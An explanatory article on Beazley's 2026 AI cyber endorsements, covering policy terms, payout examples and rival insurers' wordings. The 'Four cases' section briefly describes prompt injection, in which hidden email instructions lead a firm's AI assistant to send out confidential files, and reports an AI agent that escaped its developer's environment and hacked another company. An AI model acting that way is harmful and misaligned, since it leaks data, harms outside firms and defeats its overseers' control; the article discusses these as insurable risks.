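# Beazley's insurance cover for AI shutdowns and regulatory penalties

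## What Beazley announced in September 2026

Cyber insurance pays businesses for losses from problems with their computers and data, such as the cost of recovering from a ransomware attack or the income lost while systems are down. Insurers wrote most of these policies with criminals in mind. AI complicates this because criminals use it to attack faster and on a larger scale, and because firms that run AI can lose money when it goes wrong, even without an attacker.

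In September 2026 Beazley, a specialist insurer with a large cyber business, introduced three endorsements, which are documents added to a policy to change or clarify its terms. The first confirms that Beazley's cyber cover includes attacks in which criminals use AI. The second, AI Voluntary Shutdown, is for firms that switch off their own malfunctioning AI. The third, AI Regulatory Defence and Penalties, is for firms that face an investigation or a fine for unintentionally misusing AI.

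### The order of events

Beazley made the first announcement on 17 September. According to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), it confirmed "affirmative" AI cover, meaning wording that expressly includes losses involving AI, in its cyber and technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) policies. Tech E&O is the liability cover that technology firms buy in case their products or services cause a customer a loss. Beazley said the wording names risks that its cyber cover already included, and Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) called it a "clarifying endorsement".

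The same day, Rosanes (2026) pointed out in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* that the endorsement dealt with attackers' use of AI, and that brokers would still have to check how a policy treated the client's own use of it.

Beazley addressed that side of the problem a week later. The earliest dated report of the two further endorsements, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026), appeared late on 24 September. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) carried the news on 25 September and called the shutdown cover, but not the penalties cover, "industry-first". A week is a very short time to draft new insurance wording, so Beazley had probably been preparing all three together.

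In November, the German-language report *Beazley erweitert Cyberversicherung* (2026) described the AI covers as modules that extend Beazley's cyber insurance.

### The insurance terms

A few standard terms determine how much this cover is worth to a buyer. The examples below use an imaginary online retailer that lets an AI system set its prices.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party loss | A loss that the policyholder suffers itself | The retailer misses sales while its website is down |
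| Third-party loss | A loss that someone else suffers and claims from the policyholder | Customers sue the retailer after a leak of their card details |
| Endorsement | A document that the insurer adds to a policy to change or clarify its terms | The insurer adds a page confirming cover for AI-driven attacks |
| Policy limit | The most the insurer will pay under the policy | With a $5 million limit, a $7 million loss brings in $5 million at most |
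| Sub-limit | A lower ceiling inside the policy limit for one named kind of loss | The $5 million policy pays no more than $250,000 for an AI shutdown |
| Retention | The part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself | The retailer pays the first $50,000 of every loss |
| Business interruption cover | Cover for income that a firm loses while its operations stop or slow down | The insurer makes up the sales that the retailer missed during an outage |
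| Waiting period | The first hours of an interruption, for which the insurer pays no lost income | With a 10-hour waiting period, a 9-hour outage brings in nothing |
| Tech E&O | Liability cover for technology firms whose products or services cause a customer loss | The retailer sues the maker of its pricing software, and the maker claims on its own policy |

These terms apply together. Suppose the pricing system starts selling televisions for a dollar, and the retailer takes its shop offline for 60 hours while engineers find the fault. At $10,000 an hour, it loses $600,000 of income. The 10-hour waiting period removes $100,000 and the retention another $50,000, which leaves $450,000. If the policy has the $250,000 sub-limit, the insurer pays only $250,000 and the retailer bears the other $350,000. If the policy instead applied the sub-limit before deducting the retention, the insurer would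 pay $200,000.

If the engineers instead fix the fault in 12 hours, only two of those hours count. The retailer's $20,000 loss in those two hours is below the retention, so it receives no payout.

The sub-limit in this example is based on a real one. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reported on terms that the insurer QBE had drafted for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model and use it without paying. A QBE policy with up to $5 million of total cover would pay around $250,000 for such a loss, a twentieth of the limit. Beazley had also drafted tighter terms for some AI-related claims by April 2026, five months before it announced the new covers. Low sub-limits are common when insurers extend an old policy to a new risk. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, found that extensions for generative AI often come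 as endorsements and typically carry sub-limits or conditions.

Endorsements can also contain conditions that don't show up in the headline figure. An example is the notice at the top of the *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* from the Professional Liability Fund (PLF), which insures lawyers in Oregon. The liability cover applies only to claims that someone first makes, and the policyholder reports, within set periods. The cost of defending a claim comes out of the same limit as the damages and can use it up. Some spending may need the insurer's consent in advance. If cover for AI penalties also took defence costs out of the limit, a long investigation could use up the money before the regulator set a fine.

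### What Beazley has not published

Beazley does not appear to have published the wording of any of the three endorsements. Trade press reports and short summaries are the public record, and they leave out most of what a buyer would need:

- **Limits and deductions.** Beazley has given no policy limit, sub-limit, retention or waiting period for either of the later covers. The 60-hour claim above could bring in $450,000 or a small fraction of that.
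- **Price.** It has not said whether the endorsements cost extra or come free with the policy.
- **Countries.** It has given no list of places where it sells them. The November report suggests a German-speaking market, but names no terms. Location matters most for the penalties cover, because the law on insuring fines differs from country to country.
- **Policy forms.** An insurer usually sells several versions of its cyber policy, for firms of different sizes and in different countries. Beazley has not said which versions can carry the new endorsements.
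- **Tech E&O.** The 17 September confirmation applied to tech E&O policies as well as cyber. Insurance Journal called the two later additions "cyber cover", and Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) placed them "within its cyber policies". Neither outlet mentioned tech E&O in connection with them.

The last gap is important for companies that sell AI. A software firm that switches off a faulty product loses income, and it may also leave hundreds of customers without a service they have paid for. Those customers' claims are third-party losses and would normally fall under tech E&O. On the present evidence, such a firm can't safely assume that the new covers include them.

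Without the policy wording, it is unclear exactly what would trigger either cover. Insurance Journal described the shutdown cover as being for organisations that need to suspend malfunctioning AI "before significant financial and reputational harm occurs", while Business Quarter described a system that "has to be shut down because of performance problems". A firm that acted early on a suspicion might meet the first description but not the second. For the penalties cover, Insurance Journal referred to investigations or fines that follow a client's unintentional misuse of AI. Business Quarter referred to allegations of regulatory non-compliance, which could arise well before any formal investigation. These differences may only reflect journalists' paraphrasing, and a claims handler would go by the policy itself.

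Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) noted that the first endorsement leaves the policy's existing terms in force. A loss that the policy already excludes remains excluded even if AI played a part in it.

### Beazley and its new owner

Beazley is a specialty insurer, one that concentrates on unusual or complex risks that need expert underwriting. It works through Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many such insurers do business. Bloomberg's *Insurer Beazley Cuts Outlook as Uncertainty Fuels Competition* (2025) listed cyber, property and environmental risks among its lines. Business Quarter reported that earlier in 2026 Beazley also extended its cyber cover to physical damage to equipment and infrastructure from malicious cyber incidents.

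Beazley had commercial reasons to offer something new. In August 2025 it cut its forecast of premium growth for the year from the middle single digits to the low-to-middle single digits, and blamed growing competition. Its shares fell by as much as 9%, Bloomberg reported. When insurers are undercutting one another, broader policy wording can help them keep customers without lowering prices further. The timing is consistent with that motive, though Beazley has not given it as one.

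The announcements also came in Beazley's last weeks as an independent company. The Swiss insurer Zurich Insurance Group had agreed to buy it for £8.1 billion ($10.7 billion), and Beazley's shareholders approved the sale in April 2026. On 15 September, two days before the first AI announcement, *Zurich and Beazley deal to complete next month* (McGee, 2026) reported that the deal had received regulatory approval.

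Zurich's takeover of Beazley took effect on 1 October, at 1,310 pence per share (Howard, 2026, *Zurich Insurance Completes Acquisition of Beazley, Names New Beazley CEO*). Beazley left the London Stock Exchange the next day. Its chief executive, Adrian Cox, is leaving, and Zurich has named Kristof Terryn to run both Beazley and Zurich's own specialty business, subject to regulatory approval.

The change of owner could help or hurt the AI covers. Actuarial Post's *Zurich completes Beazley acquisition* reproduces a statement in which Zurich's chief executive, Mario Greco, promised Beazley's underwriters immediate access to Zurich's distribution network, which could put the endorsements in front of many more firms. But Zurich also wants to save at least $150 million a year by 2029, and new owners sometimes cut experimental products. Greco did not mention the AI endorsements in that statement.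 The German report from November is a modest sign that they have survived the change so far.

### Beazley's reasons and its survey

Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risks, said in Insurance Journal that the first endorsement was meant to give clients certainty. He said they should know they have protection in a cyber attack, "AI-driven or otherwise", and that when so much about AI is uncertain, "insurance policies should not add to this uncertainty".

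Business Quarter quoted him as responding to "AI changing the threat landscape" with the two later covers. The phrase suits the first endorsement better, because a threat landscape is normally made up of attackers, and an AI system can malfunction or a regulator can open an inquiry without one. Beazley has continued to stress attacks since then. In October, *Beazley warns AI sends vulnerability disclosures soaring* (Hughes, 2026) reported the insurer's view that AI is dramatically increasing the number of newly disclosed software flaws. Such an increase is a reason to worry about hacking, but it has little bearing on whether a firm's own pricing system will malfunction.

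Business Quarter offered a better rationale. Cyber policies have historically focused on malicious attacks and data breaches, but an AI system can make wrong decisions, break a rule or behave unexpectedly once it is connected to other software. A firm using the system may then have to withdraw it and lose revenue while engineers investigate. AI agents, which can use tools and complete tasks with little supervision, make this more likely because they act on their own output instead of handing it to a person for review. The US law firm Fenwick identified a similar weakness from the buyer's side. It considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks for now, but notes that insurers did not design them for regulatory exposure or liability for an AI system's output.

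Beazley also polled 3,500 business leaders for its 2026 research, and Business Quarter published some of the results. Cyber risk was the leading concern for 31% of respondents. Most (80%) agreed that AI would improve their organisation's bottom line, and 72% expected it to replace jobs within 18 months. Some 35% were turning to AI to strengthen their resilience, and 33% were spending more on cybersecurity.

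The survey figure closest to the new covers is in Beazley's *Spotlight on Cyber Threats and Tech Advances 2026* (2026). Worldwide, 33% of respondents put "AI-led tech disruption" among their top three risk concerns, with regional shares ranging from 32% to 34%. But Beazley defined the category broadly, including bias, non-performance, operational impact and the obsolescence of existing systems. A manager who fears that AI will make the firm's software out of date would count towards the 33%, though neither of the new covers is aimed at that problem.

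This is Beazley's own survey. One of the report's main takeaways is that most firms underestimate the damage from a ransomware attack or the failure of a supplier, and that insurance should take account of effects across several kinds of cover. That may well be true, but Beazley sells several kinds of cover and benefits when its customers believe this. The answers also record opinions about the future. They are reasonable evidence that executives expect to profit from AI and that a sizeable minority worry about it. A count of how many firms had switched off an AI system in the past year, and what it cost them, would be much better evidence of the need for the cover.

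## Cover that names AI and cover that is silent about it

Affirmative AI cover, such as Beazley's first endorsement, names AI losses. Silent AI cover exists only because the policy neither names nor excludes AI. For example, if a policy covers "unauthorised access" to the policyholder's computers and criminals use an AI tool to break in, the insurer should pay, even if its staff weren't thinking of AI when they wrote the policy.

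A policy that doesn't mention AI may not pay for an AI loss, because the loss still has to be of a kind the policy covers. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* describes silent cover as implicit cover for anything the insurer hasn't specifically excluded, which slightly overstates it. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* more safely defines silent AI as risks that a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes. The term copies "silent cyber", the name for cyber losses that fell under traditional policies until insurers began to exclude them or sell separate cyber cover.

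Most insurers seem to be silent about AI. On 16 September 2026, the day before Beazley's first announcement, the US research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. They read policy forms that insurers had filed with US state regulators, AI incident databases, lawsuit records and state laws. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found some insurers that exclude AI losses, some that expressly cover them, and a larger group that has taken no position. The size of this last group is an estimate, because RAND inferred it by elimination from filings in the "admitted" market, where insurers file their forms with the states, and insurers sell a good deal of US cyber cover outside that market.

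RAND thinks a policy that is silent about AI may still cover it, but that the silence makes a dispute more likely. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, passed this warning on to brokers who serve firms that use AI. By contrast, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several kinds of silent liability insurance already cover AI liability, and predict that worries about insuring it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Both views could be right, since a policyholder may well win a dispute that takes two years to resolve.

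### What the clarifying endorsement does

Beazley's endorsement of 17 September is meant to prevent that argument. If the AI risks it names were "already covered", as Beazley put it in Insurance Journal, the endorsement adds no cover, and two firms with otherwise identical Beazley policies, one with the endorsement and one without, should receive the same payment after the same AI-driven attack.

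The endorsement is still worth something to a firm that has it, because the firm is less likely to need a lawyer. If a firm sees a one-in-ten chance of a dispute over whether AI affects its claim, and the dispute would cost it $200,000, removing the doubt is worth about $20,000 to the firm, plus whatever it would pay to get its money sooner. For ordinary hacking, the chance is probably far below one in ten. Beinsure reported that QBE and several other large cyber insurers also say that AI's involvement doesn't automatically change how they treat a covered attack.

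A written term also still applies if the insurer's opinion changes. Beazley has a new owner and will have a new chief executive, and a future claims manager might take a narrower view of AI than Alessandro Lezzi does. The endorsement would still bind Beazley for as long as the policy runs.

### The argument that AI attacks were covered all along

Beazley's phrase "already covered" depends on an argument that runs roughly like this:

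1. A cyber policy covers outcomes, such as a data breach or an outage.
2. AI is one of the means by which attackers cause those outcomes.
3. Therefore the policy covers attacks that use AI.

Similarly, fire insurance pays for a burnt warehouse whether the arsonist used a match or a lighter, and the insurer doesn't need to list both.

A cyber policy normally pays for an outage or missing money only if the loss had a certain kind of cause, such as a failure of security or a fraudulent payment instruction, so the claim that these policies cover outcomes is only partly true. The definitions of those causes can depend on who did what. In March 2024 the US cyber insurer Coalition (2024) expanded its definition of a security failure or data breach to include those caused by AI technology, which it would have had little reason to do if only the outcome mattered. Insurers are also debating whether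 autonomous AI systems fit their traditional definitions of a cyber attacker, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

The claim that AI is a means holds up well when a criminal uses AI to write malicious code or find a software flaw. It fails when a company's own AI causes the problem, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy, because nobody is using the chatbot to attack the company. The argument therefore supports only cover for attackers' use of AI, which is what the endorsement addresses.

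The argument also assumes that nothing else in the policy excludes a loss because of the means used to cause it. A fire policy could exclude fires started by fireworks, and a cyber policy could exclude frauds that use AI. Recamara (2026), in *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy*, reported that on 1 January 2026 a number of insurers began to exclude AI-generated deepfake fraud from their standard cover for social engineering, the practice of tricking employees into handing over money or passwords. The argument works for policies without such exclusions, but buyers can't assume it works for others.

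### Does naming the attacker's AI leave out the policyholder's?

If Beazley's endorsement names criminals' use of AI but not the client's own, a reader might conclude that Beazley meant to leave the client's use outside the cover. This inference follows the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to mention one thing is to exclude the other). Fenwick has a similar worry that affirmative endorsements in tech E&O policies can narrow cover by limiting it to the scenarios they list.

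Beazley can reasonably reply that an endorsement that only clarifies existing cover shouldn't take any away, and that a court would be reluctant to find a hidden exclusion in a document that the insurer advertised as reassurance. Courts also read wording that can fairly bear two meanings against the party that drafted it, usually the insurer. American courts apply this rule quite readily, but English courts treat it more as a last resort, particularly when experienced businesses negotiated the contract. The rule may not help a buyer whose own broker wrote the clause.

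The rule also applies only when the wording is ambiguous. If a policy pays only after a breach of security, and a chatbot gives bad advice without any breach, the wording is clear. The customer's claim falls outside the policy with or without the endorsement.

Beazley's two later covers weaken the objection in one way and strengthen it in another. They cover losses from the client's own AI, so Beazley evidently doesn't consider all such losses uninsurable. But an insurer could also cite them as proof that its ordinary cyber policy never covered these losses, since otherwise nobody would need the extra endorsements. A client that bought only the clarifying endorsement might therefore be in a slightly weaker position than before. A sentence stating that nothing in the endorsement reduces cover available elsewhere in the policy would fix this, and brokers should ask for one if it isn't there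 already.

Beinsure noted that cases involving AI have started to reach courts in the US and elsewhere. In *Arising Out of AI*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions.

### Four cases

On 23 September, a week after the clarifying endorsement, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published *Building Resilient AI*. It describes four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud that uses a deepfake, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. In *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, Hinton (2026) pointed out that the report says each loss involves different policies but does not say which. The general design of each type of policy still allows some reasonable guesses about which ones apply.

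**Ransomware written with AI** is the easy case. Criminals use a language model to write malicious code, then lock a firm's files and demand payment. The firm claims on its cyber policy for recovery costs and lost income, and for customers' claims if the criminals also stole their data. The policy covers these losses whether or not AI wrote the code, so nobody has to prove that it did. The endorsement helps mainly by stopping an insurer from raising the use of AI as an issue.

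The AI-related data breach in AXA XL and S-RM's list is broader than this and includes harder cases. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email so that the firm's AI assistant reads them and sends out confidential files. The attacker may have used only ordinary text and no AI tool, and the AI that caused the leak belongs to the victim. The insurer Chubb's suggested questions for brokers to ask about cyber policies include ones on prompt injection and leaks through chatbots. Prompt injection looks like a security failure, so a cyber policy should probably cover it, but a buyer shouldn't rely on an endorsement about criminals' use of AI to settle the question.

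In a deepfake payment fraud, an employee might join a video call with someone who looks and sounds like the finance director, and send $800,000 to the account that this person names. Cover for hacking may not apply, because the company's network is intact, its passwords are safe, and the employee made the payment willingly. The company needs cover for social engineering or funds transfer fraud, which may be in its cyber policy, a separate crime policy, or both with different sub-limits.

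Beazley's public description doesn't make clear whether this case is covered. Lezzi's promise was about cyber attacks, and a fraud without any intrusion may not count as one under the policy. If the client never bought fraud cover, a clarifying endorsement won't add it. The case is worth checking because deepfakes are common. In the AI Incident Database that RAND examined, 599 of 713 public incidents involving generative AI (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Many of those would have cost no business any money, so the figure doesn't measure insured losses, but it suggests that insurers will see these claims regularly.

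**A chatbot that gives a customer wrong advice.** This falls under AXA XL and S-RM's category of faulty output. The customer bears the loss and then claims against the firm. There is no attacker or breach, and a cyber policy is unlikely to help. Which other policy might help depends on the firm's business and how the customer frames the complaint. Fenwick calls this "classification risk": lawyers can turn the same AI failure into several legal claims, and each may fall under a different policy.

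A software company whose chatbot is part of the product would claim on its tech E&O policy, and an accountancy firm on its professional liability policy. The imaginary online retailer would have a harder time finding cover. If its chatbot recommends the wrong charger and the customer's laptop burns out, the damage is physical, and general liability cover might pay. But since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for property damage arising from generative AI. If the chatbot promises a discount that the retailer refuses to honour, the customer's loss is financial, and possibly none of the retailer's policies will pay. The clarifying endorsement doesn't change any of this.

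In July 2026 an AI agent escaped the environment its developer was running it in and broke into another company's network, with no human attacker behind it. Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, asked whether cyber insurance was ready for such an event. The answer depends a lot on how a policy defines a "user".

For the victim, the result looks like any other intrusion, and its own cyber policy should cover it. Cover is less certain if the policy defines unauthorised access as access by a person without permission, or by a user who exceeds their permission. An AI agent isn't legally a person. It might count as a user if the definition includes software acting under somebody's account. Otherwise, the victim would have to argue that the policy covers intrusion from any source.

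The developer's position is worse, because the victim may sue it and no type of policy clearly covers the claim. Cyber liability cover usually deals with failures of the policyholder's own security, while tech E&O usually deals with services to customers, and the victim may never have been a customer. The break-in resembles a rogue employee's conduct if the developer's policy treats the agent as an authorised user, or a defect if it treats the agent as a product. Liability policies also tend to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the agent's actions were purposeful in some sense even though nobody at the company intended them. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues more generally that losses from such agents don't fit neatly into cyber, professional, product or directors' liability insurance.

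Beazley's clarifying endorsement concerns attacks in which criminals use AI, but no criminal was involved here. Coalition's 2024 wording seems to fit the victim's case better, since it requires only that AI technology caused the security failure.

Evidence is a practical problem for claims over both chatbots and agents. Joani Green of S-RM warned that traditional computer logs may not be enough to establish what happened. Even with better policy wording, a firm that hasn't kept the prompts, the AI's responses and a record of the tools it used may be unable to show what its chatbot told a customer or why its agent left its intended environment.

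The remaining AXA XL and S-RM scenario is an outage at a critical AI provider. A firm that depends on another company's model needs "dependent" business interruption cover, which pays for income lost because a supplier failed. Ordinary business interruption cover may apply only to the firm's own systems.

### How other insurers word it

Other insurers were offering affirmative cover before Beazley, and some of them name different losses.

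Coalition's 2024 endorsement was an early example of cover that names AI. Besides changing the definition of a security failure, it extended cover for funds transfer fraud to instructions that criminals send using deepfakes or any other AI technology. Coalition offered it on its Canadian cyber policies and on US policies from the surplus (non-admitted) market. RAND considered it narrower than general cover for faulty AI outputs.

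BOXX, a cyber insurer, announced its endorsement for the Cyberboxx Business policy in July 2026. The endorsement covers AI and deepfake events that involve social engineering or a security failure. Erik Tifft, BOXX's head of underwriting, said criminals can misdirect payments "without an actual breach", which is the difficulty in the deepfake case. An existing feature of the policy restores its overall limit after each incident, so one successful fraud shouldn't use up the cover for the rest of the year. Zurich has owned both BOXX and Beazley since October, and BOXX is the more explicit of the two about deepfakes.

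The specialist insurance provider CFC (2026) went further into clients' own use of AI. In June it announced AI wording for seven policies, including tech E&O, professional liability, intellectual property, media and cyber. It said it would address hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true, and model drift, where a model's performance changes over time. In September it added affirmative cover for AI-related cyber threats to most of its products for financial institutions. In *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, McGee (2026) reported AI cover in CFC's intellectual property policy the same month. CFC had announced its programme almost three months before Beazley's endorsement, so "follows" in the headline is slightly misleading.

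| Insurer | Date | Attackers' AI | The client's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | March 2024 | Security failures that AI causes; payment fraud by deepfake | Not named separately, though "AI caused" could include it |
| CFC | June and September 2026 | AI-related cyber threats | Hallucination, model drift and AI-generated content |
| BOXX | July 2026 | AI and deepfake events involving social engineering or a security failure | Not named |
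| Beazley, clarifying endorsement | September 2026 | Attacks in which criminals use AI | Not named |

CFC's approach appears to offer the most to a buyer worried about a faulty chatbot. But its announcement doesn't define drift, and almost every model's performance changes a little. A claim would depend on how much worse the model had become and whether that caused the customer's loss.

Coalition has since moved in the same direction. On 2 December 2026 it announced new endorsements that cover technology firms when a hallucination or other AI error makes them liable to a customer, Insurance Journal reported. One of its examples is a customer who sues because an AI product's performance has got worse. Coalition also treats AI-generated content like any other published content, so a firm could claim if its AI-written advertising disparaged a competitor. In under three years, Coalition went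 from naming AI as a cause of security failures and fraud to naming mistakes in a client's own AI products.

### A stronger form of old risks, or a new one?

Beinsure's account of RAND's research describes an emerging debate over whether AI makes existing risks more frequent and severe or creates different kinds of loss. RAND doesn't take a side, and the rest of its analysis contains evidence for both views. It lists AI as a "force multiplier" for familiar attacks such as phishing. It also describes "legal shock", a risk that has little to do with hacking, in which one court ruling exposes many companies at once because they all adopted the same AI practice.

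The lawsuits in RAND's research also look unlike ordinary cyber claims. Of 249 cases about generative AI, 150 concerned alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by AI developers. A company that only uses a chatbot isn't the usual defendant in those cases, so they are weak evidence of what Beazley's typical client will face.

Insurers tend to prefer the "old risks" view. Nick Line, CFC's chief underwriting officer, called AI an "accelerant of existing risk", and Serene Davis of QBE described it as an amplifier. That view suits companies that want to keep their existing policies and pricing. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk analysis to insurers, has the opposite incentive. Insurance Times (2026) reported CyberCube's argument that insurers treat AI threats as a multiplier rather than a separate class of risk, and that faster and better coordinated attacks may require fundamental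 changes to how they underwrite and model cyber risk.

The four cases suggest that AI risks vary in how new they are. AI-written ransomware is an old risk that AI may make more common. Deepfakes make an old kind of fraud much more convincing. Bad advice is old too, but a chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of customers before anyone notices. The agent that broke into another company is the best candidate for a new risk, because the existing categories are based on attacks by a person or an organisation.

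Abraham and Sharkey expect affirmative AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did, which grew from a few small products into a US business now worth $16.6 billion. That seems plausible, and silent cover for AI may shrink as it happens. Once insurers had separate cyber policies to sell, many stopped including the same protection for free in their older policies.

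## Cover for switching off a malfunctioning AI system

Many cyber policies leave a gap in cover for firms that switch off a malfunctioning AI system before it crashes. The policies pay for income lost through "system failure". Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a UK policy for the British Kendo Association, defines this as "an unintentional and unplanned interruption" of the policyholder's computers. A retailer can claim if its AI pricing system crashes and takes its online shop offline. But if the system starts selling televisions for a pound and a manager switches it off, the interruption is intentional and the retailer probably can't claim.

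Beazley's AI Voluntary Shutdown cover is for firms such as a retailer whose manager notices an AI system malfunctioning and switches it off. Business Quarter described it as cover for business interruption or lost earnings when a firm has to shut an AI system down. Beazley has made little else public about how it works. Its other cyber policies are the best guide to the rest, because insurers usually reuse existing definitions in new endorsements.

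### The older clause for cyber attacks

Insurers first faced this problem with hacking. A firm that finds ransomware on one server may sensibly disconnect all the others to stop it spreading, which halts the business even though most of its computers still work. An insurer that paid only for the damage the hackers caused would penalise the firm for containing the attack.

The kendo association's policy addresses deliberate shutdowns in an endorsement called Voluntary Shutdown Coverage. For business interruption purposes, the endorsement treats a deliberate shutdown as a security breach if an intruder or malicious code has got past the firm's security. The firm needs Beazley's consent beforehand and may shut down only as much as is necessary to limit the loss. The endorsement also covers a shutdown that a government body orders after such an attack, and the firm doesn't need Beazley's consent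 for that.

Beazley will pay at most £250,000 for a shutdown under this policy, half of the £500,000 policy limit, and the association bears the first £1,000. The whole policy cost £138.88 for the year, including tax, so the shutdown clause can't have added much to the price. But a kendo association loses little income when its computers are off, and a large retailer would pay far more.

The endorsement was on a Canadian policy that Beazley (2024) issued for 2024–25 and on a UK quote from Beazley (2025) for cover starting in March 2026. In the US, voluntary shutdown became a standard term in April 2025, when Beazley updated its main US cyber policy as Breach Response 5.0. The update added it to the business interruption cover, so clients no longer needed a separate endorsement. Beazley also promised not to withhold consent unreasonably anywhere in the policy.

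The AI cover is new because it does not require an attacker. Under the older clause, a business decision becomes an insured event only if there was a break-in, and investigators can usually find evidence of one. When a firm stops its own faulty AI, there is no break-in, so its claim depends on what counts as a malfunction under the policy.

### How a claim would probably work

| Question | What Beazley has made public | What its other cyber policies suggest |
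|---|---|---|
| What counts as a malfunction? | A "malfunctioning" system or one with "performance problems", with no definition | Very little, because their definitions deal with attacks and interruptions |
| Who decides to stop? | The policyholder | The policyholder, with Beazley's prior consent |
| What must the firm show? | That it needed to suspend the AI before significant harm occurred | That it shut down no more than necessary, and that this interrupted its business |
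| When does payment start? | Nothing | After a waiting period, which is 8 hours in the kendo association's policy |
| What income counts? | "Business interruption or lost earnings" | Lost profit, plus running costs that the firm can't avoid |
| When does it end? | Nothing | 180 days after the interruption began, at the latest |

The hardest question is what counts as a malfunction. A website outage is obvious, but a faulty AI system may keep giving quick, confident answers that are wrong. Recamara wrote that existing wordings "were not built to define" such risks. An insurer could define a malfunction as a departure from the system's specification. That would suit a warehouse scanner that must read 99% of labels correctly, but few firms have such a specification for a chatbot. The insurer could instead compare the system with its own past performance, or list particular failures, such as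 setting prices below cost.

All of these definitions would be hard to apply to a system that follows a bad instruction. Suppose the retailer tells its pricing system to sell as many televisions as possible, and it does so by cutting the price to a pound. The retailer would call this a malfunction, but the insurer could reply that the software did what the retailer asked. AI systems quite often reach a stated goal in ways nobody wanted, so buyers should ask whether such cases count as malfunctions.

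A requirement for prior consent could be expensive if the system malfunctions at 2am on a Sunday. If the retailer is losing £20,000 an hour on underpriced televisions, waiting three hours for the insurer's reply costs £60,000. Other insurers have relaxed this requirement. Coalition's *What does the Systems Failure Amendment Endorsement change* explains that the endorsement removes the need for written consent, so a phone call is enough. Zurich's *Cyber Security and Liability Policy* allows approval after the event when the policyholder couldn't reasonably get written consent in time. That provision applies to emergency costs, not lost income, but an insurer could extend it to shutdowns. Until a buyer has seen the wording, the safest plan is to ask for consent, record the time of the call, and stop the system anyway if waiting would clearly cost more than the claim is worth.

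The firm also has to show that the shutdown was necessary to prevent a loss. Records of wrong prices and failed tests would help, as would an estimate of how much the firm would have lost by leaving the system on. The insurer will probably ask whether a smaller step would have worked. If the retailer could have gone back to last week's price list in an hour and kept the shop open, the insurer may not cover the rest of a six-day closure. A firm with a good manual fallback may have no claim at all, since the cover pays only if the business is interrupted.

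The kendo association's policy pays up to £50,000 for a specialist outside firm to prepare the proof of a business interruption loss. The proof is due within six months after the end of the policy period. In its newer US policy, Beazley counts the six months from the discovery of the loss.

The waiting period starts when the business stops, not when the AI first malfunctions, so a pricing system could set bad prices for two days without using up any of it. Some insurers never pay for income lost during the waiting period. Others pay from the first hour of the interruption once it has lasted longer than the waiting period. CFC's *Cyber product enhancements* (2025) calls the first approach a "time retention" and the second a "time franchise".

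The waiting period in the kendo association's policy appears to work as a threshold. Once it has passed, the policy pays for "all" business interruption loss above the retention, counting from the start of the interruption. With an eight-hour waiting period, a firm that has been offline for seven hours would have a reason to stay offline for another. This is part of the wider question of whether such cover affects when firms switch systems off.

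Few AI shutdowns would use all of the 180-day limit. A firm might spend three weeks retraining a model, or might decide never to switch it back on. If the firm abandons the model, the insurer would probably cover the lost income only for as long as it reasonably takes to return to the old way of working, because any later losses would result from the firm's choice to do without the system.

### A worked example

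In an invented example, a British retailer switches off its AI for six days. It loses £120,000 a day in revenue but saves £40,000 a day in costs, mostly on goods it no longer has to buy. Its net loss is £80,000 a day, or £480,000 in total. Its policy has a £3 million limit, a 12-hour waiting period and a £50,000 retention.

| | Waiting period as a deduction | Waiting period as a threshold |
|---|---|---|
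| Loss over six days | £480,000 | £480,000 |
| Income lost in the first 12 hours | −£40,000 | No deduction |
| Retention | −£50,000 | −£50,000 |
| Payable | £390,000 | £430,000 |
| Payable with a 10% sub-limit | £300,000 | £300,000 |

The two ways of treating the waiting period differ by £40,000. A sub-limit of 10% matters more and cancels that difference, because it caps the payment at £300,000 either way. If the waiting period is a deduction, the retailer reaches the cap after just under five days and bears the full £80,000 a day after that. At the kendo association's proportion of 50%, the cap would be £1.5 million, and the retailer wouldn't reach it for almost 20 days. At 5%, the proportion that QBE drafted for LLMjacking, it would reach the cap in three days. Life Insurance International reported that Beazley, too, had drafted tighter terms for some AI-related claims, so a buyer should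 probably ask for the sub-limit first.

The £80,000 a day is simple to calculate under the US policy, which defines lost income as revenue minus the costs saved. The kendo association's policy instead adds the profit the firm would have made to the running costs it still has to pay. If the retailer would have made a profit of £30,000 a day and still owes £50,000 a day in wages, rent and other running costs, the total is also £80,000.

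A real claim would probably be smaller, because some customers wait. According to Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, sales that are delayed but not lost don't count. If a quarter of the retailer's customers come back the following week to buy what they wanted, and its savings shrink in the same proportion, the loss falls to £360,000. If the waiting period is treated as a deduction, the insurer subtracts £30,000 for the first 12 hours and £50,000 for the retention. It then pays £280,000, and the 10% sub-limit no longer reduces the payment.

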